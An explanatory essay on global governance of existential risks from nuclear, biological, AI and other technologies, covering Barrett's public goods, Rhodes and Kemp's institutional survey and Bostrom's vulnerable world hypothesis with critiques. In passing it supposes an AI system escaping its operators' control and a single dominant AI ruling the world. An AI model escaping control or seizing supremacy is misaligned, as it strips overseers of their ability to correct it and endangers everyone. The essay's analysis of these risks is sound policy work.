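# Governing existential risks from several dangerous technologies at once: what institutions are proposed and who could choose them

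## Several dangerous technologies and no institution in charge of them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide disaster, often defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people today). The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3–6% of humanity, falls below that threshold. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and technologies not yet invented could each reach it. Separate treaties and agencies deal with some of these dangers, hardly anyone deals with others, and no institution has authority over all of them.

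The boundaries of both definitions are debatable. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, count any risk that could plausibly lead to such an outcome, so a danger can qualify before anyone has estimated its probability. They also suggest that a worldwide collapse of civilisation could be the lower bound of an existential catastrophe, because nobody knows how a collapse would unfold in a world that still contained weapons of mass destruction.

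Global governance is the making, monitoring and enforcing of rules across borders without a world government. The lack of a world government matters because safety from a worldwide disaster is a public good. One country can benefit from it without reducing the benefit to others, and nobody can exclude a country that doesn't contribute. Within a state, the government can provide public goods by levying taxes and issuing orders. Between states, as the economist Scott Barrett wrote in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), supply has to be voluntary and the arrangements have to be self-enforcing, so members must find it in their own interest to join and comply.

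An invented example shows why this often fails. Ten states can each pay 2 units towards a safeguard, and every payment brings 1 unit of benefit to each of the ten. If all of them pay, each receives 10 and gains 8 after its own payment. If one state stays out while the other nine pay, it receives 9 and spends nothing, so it gains 9. A state does better by not paying whatever the others do, because its own payment costs it 2 and returns only 1. If every state reasons this way, nobody pays and nobody gains anything. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each actor does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed.

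Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, addresses one part of the problem. Some states would contribute money or forgo a weapon if they knew that the others were doing the same. They can check through declarations, inspectors, sensors or satellite images. But verification doesn't change what a state gains or loses by cheating, so a state that catches another cheating still needs a way to penalize it.

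### Four kinds of global public good

How hard it is to cooperate depends on whose efforts determine the outcome. Scott Barrett classified global public goods this way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and four of his categories are relevant to dangerous technologies.

A best single effort needs only one capable actor. The usual example is deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources commentary from the time of the 2007 Bali climate conference, argues that a single country would find it worthwhile to pay for the whole operation, and that engineering would be the only real constraint. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review that shares its title with Barrett's book, is less confident, because the leaders of each capable state would prefer another capable state to bear the cost. In AI, the nearest counterpart would be a dependable method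 of keeping a very capable system under human control, which one laboratory could find and publish for everybody. Unlike asteroid deflection, this would require a second step, because every other developer would still have to adopt the method.

With a weakest-link good, the outcome depends on whoever does least. Smallpox eradication worked this way. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Resources points out that smallpox would still be with us if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. Engineered pathogens have the same structure. If ninety-nine of the hundred laboratories handling a dangerous virus never let it escape, whether it escapes still depends on the hundredth. Rich states therefore have a selfish reason to pay for laboratory safety in poor ones. Barrett also suggested that a stable community of states might itself count as a global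 public good, because a failed state can be the weak link in any effort that requires everybody.

A total-effort good depends on the sum of what all countries do. Here the dangerous technology is the burning of fossil fuels. Because the climate responds to the world's combined emissions, each country gains little from its own cuts and is tempted to wait for the others. Barrett contrasted two treaties of this kind. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out or broke the rules. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only the 38 wealthiest countries and left more than 150 free to carry on as before. Anomaly finds the contrast plausible but incomplete. The chemicals that damage the ozone layer had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, which may explain why negotiators could agree on sanctions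 only in the Montreal Protocol. If that is right, a strict agreement is easiest to get when countries lose least by giving up the technology, and would be harder to get for technologies that promise great wealth or military advantage.

Barrett discusses mutual restraint in a separate chapter, under the heading "agreeing what states ought not to do". Nuclear testing is an example. A state with nuclear weapons might gain from testing while its rivals abstain, but all of them are probably safer if none tests. Abstaining costs a state little money, so who pays matters less here than in the other kinds, and verification matters more. The organisation preparing for a comprehensive test ban therefore runs a worldwide monitoring network, although the treaty is not yet in force.

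A single technology can raise several of these problems at once. Protection against an engineered virus calls for a vaccine, which one country might develop alone, but also for careful laboratories everywhere and states that abstain from weapons programmes. A body that is good at funding vaccines may be bad at inspecting laboratories.

Anomaly also objects to Barrett's extension of the concept of global public goods to international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly argues that the concept is useful because it picks out results that everybody can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments, and that these bans do not qualify. The absence of nuclear war plainly passes that test. A halt to the development of advanced AI may not, since many governments and companies expect to gain from the technology. In such a case, the parties disagree first about whether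 the proposed good is beneficial, and only then about who should contribute to it.

### How separate risks add up

One reason to consider several technologies together is that their risks accumulate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four independent dangers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, over one year and 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%, over a century. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is therefore about 33%, compared with about 9.5% for any one of the dangers alone.

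Suppose next that a treaty eliminates one of the four risks. The chance over the century is then 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, which is still about 26%. If somebody later invents another equally dangerous technology, the chance returns to 33%. Halving all four risks would lower the chance to 18%, about the same as eliminating two.

These results assume that the dangers are equal. If one of the four carried a risk of 0.3% a year and the other three shared the remaining 0.1%, the total over the century would again be about 33%, but removing the largest danger would bring it below 10%. A single good treaty could then remove most of the risk. The dangers are also probably not independent. A war between great powers could raise the chance of nuclear use, biological attack and reckless haste with AI, so preventing it would lower several risks without regulating any of the technologies. The yearly risk is also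 unlikely to stay constant for a hundred years.

The sum of the risks is a reason to address every serious danger, but a much weaker reason to put them all under one institution, since four separate treaties that worked would lower the total just as well. The case for a common institution needs other reasons, such as gaps between the existing bodies or the lack of any body for a new technology.

### What Rhodes and Kemp found

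Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, looked for such gaps. They first published their survey in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation (Kemp and Rhodes, 2019), and republished it in 2024. It therefore describes the institutions as they were in 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic and the present generation of AI systems.

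Rhodes and Kemp examined eight hazards one at a time: nuclear war; pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare; AI; climate change; solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space; asteroid impact; super-volcanic eruption; and unknown risks. Most of these categories came from an earlier report by the foundation. For each hazard, they looked at the relevant treaties and international organisations, and at bodies outside government such as expert networks, campaign groups and companies. They called each set a regime complex, meaning overlapping institutions that deal with the same problem without a hierarchy among them, and noted what it covers, what it leaves out and what needs attention. They treated inequality and ecological collapse separately, as drivers that leave societies more vulnerable to all the hazards.

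The survey rests on two experts' reading of the institutions, with no scoring rule that another team could apply to compare results. Its maps are representative but not necessarily complete, and the two experts could not assess how far intelligence agencies share information about new threats. The survey also records what institutions are supposed to do, which is only weak evidence of how much they reduce the danger.

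Within those limits, Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, usually without strong means of securing compliance, and largely or completely neglects solar geoengineering and the catastrophic uses of AI. Even for a single hazard, the bodies involved differ in membership and mandate. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks or the task of foreseeing them. The UN's office for disaster risk reduction concentrates on natural hazards below the catastrophic scale. The Security Council's mandate covers risks that arise from conflict, but not a laboratory accident or an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

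Resources were not allocated in proportion to the danger either. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had around 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million, while the convention against biological weapons had a support unit of three people. Rhodes and Kemp estimated that super-volcanic eruptions happen roughly once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids had a UN committee, a warning network and a group for planning space missions, while no global organisation had a mandate over volcanic risk. This may be partly because space agencies might be able to deflect an asteroid, whereas nobody knows how to stop a volcanic eruption.

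Creating a new body for each new technology would close some gaps but also create new problems. Rhodes and Kemp note that existing intergovernmental bodies are short of money, that poorer states struggle to take part in a growing number of forums, and that overlapping rules are more likely to conflict. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods saw an advantage in separate bodies, because each can build up specialist knowledge, but also used smallpox to illustrate a drawback. The World Health Organization (WHO) led the eradication campaign but had neither the means nor the authority to intervene in Sudan's long civil war. Eradication may have been possible only because of a break in that war.

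### The main institutions and their powers

Some of these arrangements have changed since 2019. The dates in the last column differ because the institutions move at very different speeds.

| Technology | Main agreement or body | Power to inspect | Power to enforce | Recent status, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty; International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The IAEA inspects civil nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons; the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors voluntarily | The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026 |
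| Biological weapons | Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention | None under the convention; the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use | A member can complain to the Security Council | In 2022 the members set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification |
| Pathogens and pandemics of any origin | WHO; International Health Regulations; WHO Pandemic Agreement | None without the state's consent | None over national laws or policies | The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025; signature has to wait for an annex on sharing pathogens, and entry into force for 60 ratifications |
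| Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention; OPCW | Routine inspection of declared sites; inspection of other sites at a member's request | The members can suspend a state's rights and refer grave cases to the UN | In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile |
| AI | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI; Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None | None | The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026; the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in 2026 |
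| Solar geoengineering | A 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity; a 1976 convention against hostile modification of the environment | None | None over civilian use; the 2010 decision does not bind, and the United States is outside the biodiversity convention | Members reaffirmed the decision in 2016; in 2024 the UN Environment Assembly failed to agree on a resolution |

Chemical weapons have the strongest arrangement, with a complete ban and a standing inspectorate. But serious cases of cheating ultimately go to the UN Security Council, as they do for nuclear and biological weapons. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto action, and these are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so enforcement is weakest against the states with the largest arsenals.

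The WHO Pandemic Agreement shows how little authority states would give an international body, even soon after a pandemic had killed millions. It expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. The agreement may improve preparation and the sharing of vaccines, but it does not create a body to inspect laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens.

The most institutional activity has been on AI. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp wrote that no part of international law directly governed the development of machines with roughly human-level abilities, and that companies and experts had filled the gap themselves. The UN General Assembly settled the terms of a scientific panel and a global dialogue in August 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) nonetheless described global AI governance as increasingly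 fragmented, and attributed this to differences in countries' development, capacity and priorities. In July 2026, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe and fair development. Chinese institutions wrote most of both reports and China proposed the new organisation, so readers may want to treat the reports' praise of such efforts with some caution.

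The 2026 report also assessed the national arrangements that an international check on AI would have to build on, using public information on 24 countries with a cutoff of 31 August 2026. Six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and seven had them for warning other countries of risks or holding joint exercises. The report leaves out military uses and warns against treating the sample as a ranking. The low counts still matter for verification, because a country that does not collect reports of its own AI failures has little to show foreign inspectors.

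### Three answers and a prior question

Writers who find this situation too dangerous, or who fear the proposed remedies, give three broad answers. Some want a world authority that could impose its decisions on catastrophic technologies on every state. Others favour a multilateral regime that covers several technologies, with rules and bodies that states create by agreement and can usually leave. A third group defends dispersed control, in which many states, firms and communities manage the dangers with no common authority above them, partly because this group distrusts what such an authority might become.

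All three camps discuss what "we" or "humanity" should build. But governments sign the treaties, companies decide which systems to develop, and voters, where they have a vote, choose among candidates who mostly campaign on other issues. Whether any of these actors, alone or together, could choose among the three arrangements is a question that comes before which arrangement is best.

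## The case for a world authority able to prevent any technological catastrophe

Governments usually negotiate a treaty on a dangerous technology after it exists, when they can see what it does. The best-known argument for a world authority starts from the worry that this may one day be too late. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that surviving future inventions as well as existing weapons would take much more effective policing within states and much stronger global governance.

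### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls and no black ones, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. It cannot return a ball to the urn, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

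Bostrom illustrates the luck with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government that banned physics research would have had to close university departments without saying why, and some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed. Confiscating glass, metal and batteries would have been nearly impossible. In the more optimistic of Bostrom's two endings, many cities are destroyed, the survivors live without glass or electricity, and informers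 and police raids enforce the ban.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
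- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few "the apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for over a decade. A death toll of 15% would be more than double the combined share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression. The threshold is somewhat higher than the 10% of deaths that often defines a global catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because he thought the danger of a catastrophe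 well short of extinction would be enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since people could leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. Its "at some point" could mean ten years or a thousand, so another peaceful century would not refute it.

### Four types of vulnerability

A type 1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilisation. "Easy nukes" is the model case. A more destructive attack can be harder to carry out and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could produce a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate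 civilisation, and Bostrom thinks it would probably come within a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. This is a guess, though he points out that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

In a type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have come through fairly unharmed, so each side would have had a reason to strike before the other did. Ordinary leaders with no wish to end the world might have started the war out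 of fear. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligent AI could create a similar incentive if the leading developer had to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing its lead to a less careful rival.

A type 2b vulnerability arises from small harms that add up. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, normal economic activity might have put the world on course for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. In this "worse global warming" scenario, almost everybody would have a reason to contribute to the devastation of civilisation, though nobody could cause it alone.

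Type 0 covers accidents that nobody foresees. The people responsible would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they believed that the benefits outweighed the dangers. Bostrom's clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into "strange matter", an outcome to which physicists assign a negligible probability. He considers a mistake about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere a less clear example, because fear of a German bomb might have led American scientists in the 1940s to accept even a known 1% risk. They correctly calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, but American scientists did miscalculate in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

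The remedies differ accordingly.

| Remedy | Type 0: unforeseen accident | Type 1: easy mass destruction | Type 2a: powerful actors with a reason to strike | Type 2b: small harms that add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More caution by one actor | Helps if those who follow are careful too | Almost no help | Little help | Almost no help |
| Changing people's preferences | Little help, since nobody intends harm | Little help, since a few remaining attackers may be enough | Useful, since only a few states have to change | Little help, since even small gains tempt many people |
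| Preventive policing | Little direct help | The main remedy | Little help, and could make war more likely | Needed only where harmful acts are hard to observe |
| Strong global governance | Could hold back other developers once somebody suspects a danger | Needed where a state will not police its own territory | The main remedy | The main remedy where states leave the effort to others |

Bostrom does not match type 0 with preferences, policing or governance, so those three entries are inferences from his definition.

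### Why Bostrom rejects the other remedies as general solutions

According to this hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely if technology keeps advancing while people's motives stay diverse and policing and global governance stay weak. A remedy therefore has to change at least one of these four conditions. Bostrom argues that only better policing and stronger global governance could protect against most black balls, including ones nobody has thought of.

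Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom regards that as unrealistic, and as an existential catastrophe itself, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Selective restraint is more promising. For example, scientists could avoid research into enriching uranium with lasers, which might make bomb material easier to produce, and put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. It can put a defence in place before the corresponding weapon arrives, or at least shorten the time between the weapon's arrival and the defence's. It offers no lasting protection if attack keeps its advantage over defence however far both advance.

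Changing people's preferences might work with a handful of governments, but it would do much less about the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might lower the type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would require one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. For example, suppose that the residual has 8,000 members and that the number of successful attackers needed lies between 1 and 8,000. That range spans about 13 doublings, and suppose each is equally likely to contain the number. Cutting the residual to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the weapon requires more than 4,000 attackers, which is the last doubling, so the risk falls by about one-thirteenth, or 8%.

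To illustrate type 2b, Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person a share of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would be enough to tempt half the world. If people became more altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% to tempt that many, the change would avert disaster only if the act saved them between the old threshold and 2%.

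Secrecy can delay the spread of a dangerous discovery, but other scientists may make it again. Publication is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen when many people can each do it independently and only one has to misjudge it. If 300 well-meaning scientists know a dangerous result and each independently has a 1% chance of deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Controls on materials can work for plutonium but would be useless against a weapon made from household goods. Deterrence fails with people who do not mind being caught or killed.

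This shows that none of these measures is a general solution, but not that they would fail in combination. If four independent safeguards each stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in sixteen would succeed. Bostrom would presumably answer that the safeguards are not independent, because "easy nukes" would defeat secrecy, material controls and deterrence at the same time. Partial measures could therefore be adequate for the next decade's biotechnology and still fail against the worst type 1 technology. The strength of the elimination argument depends on how likely that technology is.

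### What preventive policing would involve

For type 1 vulnerabilities, states would have to be able to stop anybody who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines an extreme version of this capability, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with multidirectional cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can conceal identities until an investigation requires them, and software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian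 names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could monitor the entire world for less than 1% of world GDP, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of what the equipment would cost now. He expects that at that price, savings on ordinary crime would more than cover the expense.

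Accuracy may be a greater obstacle than money. Suppose the world contains 8,000 would-be attackers, and in one year the system identifies 99% of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 7,900 attackers and 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every attacker. Questioning them all might be tolerable, but imprisoning them would be harder to accept. Bostrom thinks, though, that after the loss of a few great cities the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

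The system would also miss 80 of the 8,000 attackers, which would be far too many if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions. Under the assumptions of the example about halving the residual, that reduction would prevent only about half of the possible devastations. Policing would therefore have the same weakness as changing preferences unless it were nearly perfect, and Bostrom does specify "extremely high reliability". Nobody has shown that software and officers could achieve this, particularly against people who had studied how to deceive them.

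### Why policing also needs global governance

A state with perfect control of its own territory could still launch a first strike. Such control could even make war more likely, because governments that are better at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens have fought the bloodiest wars. Type 2a vulnerabilities therefore require an institution with authority over states. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check that nobody rebuilt them, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

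Governance without policing would also fail, because an order from a global institution can't stop a lone attacker unless someone on the spot can enforce it. For the most dangerous pathogens, both would have to cover every country. If one state declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, an attacker could work there and endanger the whole world. Bostrom compares such a state, even if otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates or terrorists. Smallpox eradication had the same weakest-link problem, but here the global institution would be able to compel the uncooperative state to comply.

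Unlike an ordinary treaty, the global governance Bostrom wants could compel states even when they have very strong incentives to break an agreement or never sign it. Its power could be limited to preventing wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst environmental disasters, since the hypothesis gives no reason for a global body to set tax rates or run schools. The argument also doesn't require the authority to be legitimate. One superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would satisfy it as well as a powerful multilateral institution would.

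### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain.

The definition concerns what the agency can do and leaves its form open. A singleton could be a democratic or tyrannical world government, a single dominant AI system, or a set of moral and legal norms so widely shared that people everywhere enforced them. With such norms, the world could keep its 200 or so states and have no global president, parliament or army, provided that no state could defy the norms. A singleton might also strictly limit its own power, for instance to enforcing a short list of rules against weapons of mass destruction.

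A singleton, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, could close the gap in global governance described by the vulnerable world hypothesis, but closing that gap does not require so much power. For example, a body that reliably stops nuclear rearmament needs protection against states that want to rearm, but it does not need to be able to defeat every political challenge forever. That ability would secure a singleton whether it was good or bad, so a bad one would be almost impossible to undo.

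Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny and of a world order with a single point of failure, but doesn't try to weigh it. He also lists possible benefits, including less crime, fewer wars and lower military spending. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His argument does not go as far as recommending the Panopticon for the world as it is now, although some people describe it that way.

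### Whether black balls are likely

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with his own "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen describes a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. Both could be true, since a technology might repeatedly kill 15% of humanity without ending civilisation.

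For most of his life Nielsen assumed the world was friendly, as he thinks many scientists and technologists still do. He came to doubt it partly because dangerous possibilities can look absurd until someone understands the science. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a fire that burned the sand and spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example illustrates how a world could be vulnerable without its inhabitants having any reason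 to suspect it.

Nielsen argues that simple means of destruction may exist even though chance has not produced them by now. Chance has produced very few of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, whereas somebody who understands the underlying science can search for the harmful ones deliberately. He also notes that energy is only a small part of the difficulty of making nuclear weapons. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kiloton explosion costs around $50,000. The weapons are hard to build largely because fissile material is scarce, but that is a contingent fact, and the next dangerous technology might not have a similar obstacle.

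None of this tests the hypothesis. As Nielsen says, the claim concerns all possible future technologies, and even if someone invented a cheap doomsday device, that would not show that its invention had been nearly inevitable. Discoveries can make the hypothesis more or less plausible, but readers will disagree about how much, partly because of their training. Nielsen suspects that physicists and biologists, who have often seen simple rules produce startling effects, find it easier to believe than economists do.

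Another reason for doubt is that very few people want to destroy civilisation, and those who do would also need the knowledge and the means. People who threaten destruction to achieve some other goal may accept a compromise, while those who want destruction for its own sake are fewer, and probably less competent and less well connected. Existing technology already seems to make terrible acts possible, yet catastrophic attacks have not happened. They may be harder than they look, the people who want them may be less capable than pessimists believe, or present safeguards may be better.

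This record is encouraging about the technologies of the past few decades, but it is weaker evidence about a future weapon that is much easier to use, which is the kind the hypothesis concerns. The rarity of attackers is also less reassuring if one is enough. And the scarcity of fanatics doesn't matter for types 2a and 2b, in which frightened governments or ordinary people pursuing ordinary gains cause the damage. Someone who dismissed type 1 altogether would have little reason left to want universal surveillance, but could still want a global body to restrain states.

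### Whether defences catch up

The urn metaphor can mislead because a technology's danger, unlike a ball's colour, varies with the society that has it. Nielsen points out that fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building regulations. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm in another that is immune to it. On this view, a society's vulnerability depends on all the technologies and institutions it has at a given time, and people can reduce it by improving their defences.

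Bostrom accepts part of this. In his account, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy means of destruction and closes when preventing unacceptable damage becomes affordable. For some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, that may never happen. An effective defence might also arrive ten years after the weapon, or protect only the countries that can pay for it. But the hypothesis allows for a world in which defences usually arrive in time, and the case for permanent surveillance is weaker if one is less confident that attack will stay ahead.

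Defenders would gain time if they knew in advance where the dangers were. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, when researchers could identify catastrophic technologies in advance and choose not to develop them. He proposes a map of possible technologies that shows which ones depend on which others, like the "tech tree" of a strategy game. He compares using such a map to the work of a car mechanic, who can find the likely cause of a breakdown without knowing every part in detail. He also points to formal methods for ranking technologies under uncertainty, which researchers have applied to the aerospace industry.

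The objection is somewhat overstated, since Bostrom suggests that the balls might have textures that give a clue to their colours. Foreseeing an unknown means of mass destruction is also much harder than ranking options in aerospace. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who think the map impossible, citing experts who wrongly declared other things impossible. The sceptics could be wrong here too, but these examples don't show that the map could be made. A good map would also help attackers. If it did locate a black ball, somebody would still have to prevent every laboratory in the world from drawing it, which is again a problem of global governance.

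### Whether the capacity has to exist in advance

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to act if they waited to see a black ball before taking the extraordinary measures it would justify. Decades of effort during the Cold War brought only limited nuclear disarmament, although both sides accepted that the danger was real and the arms race cost well over $10 trillion in today's money. Negotiating an agreement takes years, and one reluctant state can delay it for years more. But a type 1 technology could be used within days or hours of its discovery, for instance if a biology laboratory published a result and a blogger then explained how to turn it into a weapon. Governments could not improvise a worldwide surveillance system in that time. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of its powers unused.

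Standby surveillance would have drawbacks from the first day, though. Officials would be tempted to use the equipment against ordinary crime or peaceful protest. People who believed they were being watched might be less willing to explore unpopular ideas. Governments that trusted the system might also neglect vaccines, shelters and other safeguards they would need if it failed. And the software could not flag preparations for an attack with an unknown technology until someone had specified what to look for. Having cameras already in place might still save time, because programmers could update the software within hours of a discovery.

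Ćirković suggests that surveillance could even produce attackers. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after her family is persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so limiting such rule would reduce the danger at its source. A novel can illustrate this mechanism but isn't evidence of how common it is. Moreover, if Bostrom is right that halving the residual would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it through oppression should raise the risk by a similarly small amount.

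For the near term, Bostrom recommends narrower measures. Laboratories could screen staff who handle dangerous pathogens, a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everyone else, and suppliers could check their customers. These steps would restrict freedom far less than universal monitoring, and they address a danger that biologists can already describe. But Bostrom cautions that they protect only against particular scenarios, perhaps only for a while, and that dealing with unforeseen technologies in general may require fundamental change. People who reject the general system can accept all of this and still decide that the remaining risk is worth bearing.

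The choice would be easier if surveillance could be made much less dangerous. Bostrom mentions "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to approve any use of the system, and officials would see only the information they legitimately needed. Cryptographic methods of this kind exist, including one that lets police find the phone numbers that were present near several crime scenes without seeing any others. Nielsen, who is very reluctant to accept the Panopticon, asks whether engineers could go further and design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, since no mathematical proof could cover the behaviour of real institutions. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to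 have done individuals so little harm, given how much they know. He is also hopeful because governments have built most surveillance systems with little outside oversight, so designers have hardly begun to explore the alternatives. Apple's record is weak evidence that preventive policing would do little harm, however, because Apple has no power to arrest its customers.

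## The case for one multilateral regime covering several technologies

Unlike a world authority, a multilateral regime depends on the agreement of its members. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons work this way, but each covers only one kind of weapon. Several lawyers, researchers and UN officials have proposed one such regime for many dangerous technologies, including ones not yet invented.

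Since separate treaties could also lower the total risk, the case for a common regime has to rest on problems that they handle badly.

### Why treat several technologies together

In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, the American technology writer Jamie Metzl compares tackling each danger separately to making a new vaccine for every strain of influenza. He would prefer the equivalent of a universal vaccine, aimed at what he sees as the common problem, the world's inability to solve collective action problems. He argues that success against pandemics would be little comfort if a nuclear war followed. He wants work on individual dangers to continue, but without governments reinventing the same tools for each one. A registry of risky research, a scientific panel or a training programme for regulators created for one field could serve as a model for others.

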